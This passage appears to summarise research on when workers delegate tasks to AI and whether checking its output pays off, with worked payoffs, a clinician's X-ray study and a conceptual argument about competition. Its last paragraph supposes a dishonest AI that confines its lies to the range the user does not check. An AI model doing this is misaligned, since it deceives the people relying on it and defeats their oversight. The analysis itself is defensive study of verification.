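In their illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to her and failure is worth −6. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, doing the task herself is worth 4.5, while unchecked delegation is worth 3.1. She therefore prefers unchecked delegation when her effort costs more than 1.4. If that cost rises only slightly, from 1.3 to 1.5, she switches from doing every task to delegating every task, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

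The operator's skill at checking can change this result. Suppose doing the task costs her 1.5. If she is good at finding errors, she can catch 60% of them at a cost of about 0.76, so checking is worthwhile and raises the success rate to 81%. If she is poor at it and would catch only 17% at a cost of 1, she is better off not checking.

Her employer has more at stake than she does. In the illustration, the employer gets 7.1 when she does the task herself, 4.9 when she delegates without checking and 8.7 when she delegates and checks well. A better AI can make matters worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes attractive to poor checkers whose effort costs between 0.7 and 1.4, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Overestimating the AI has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that employers reward checking directly when they can observe it.

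They also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' diagnoses in 17 cases. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 15 and spent about a third less time on each case. The AI alone matched them in 14. The model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, but 38 cases are far too few to establish this.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that competition can further discourage checking. AI output can look competent without being accurate, so users have to find the errors themselves, which is hardest for those who know little about the subject. Users who care most about speed gradually stop checking. Careful users then fall behind and may have to do the same, even if everyone would be better off with more checking. Hila's argument is conceptual, with no estimate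 of how common this is, but it identifies a harm that a single operator's calculation leaves out.

In Huang and colleagues' model, the AI makes errors at a known rate and does not try to hide them. An operator who suspects dishonesty can follow recommendations within a trusted range and check the rest. Suppose the investor trusts recommendations between 33% and 67%, and each check reveals the right share. Her worst-case loss falls from 0.059 to 0.040. She checks about half of all decisions, so this is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 0.035. In the worst case, her checks never catch a lie, because a dishonest AI stays within the range she doesn't check. She still gains from checking because she can now follow an honest AI when the right share is very high or very low.
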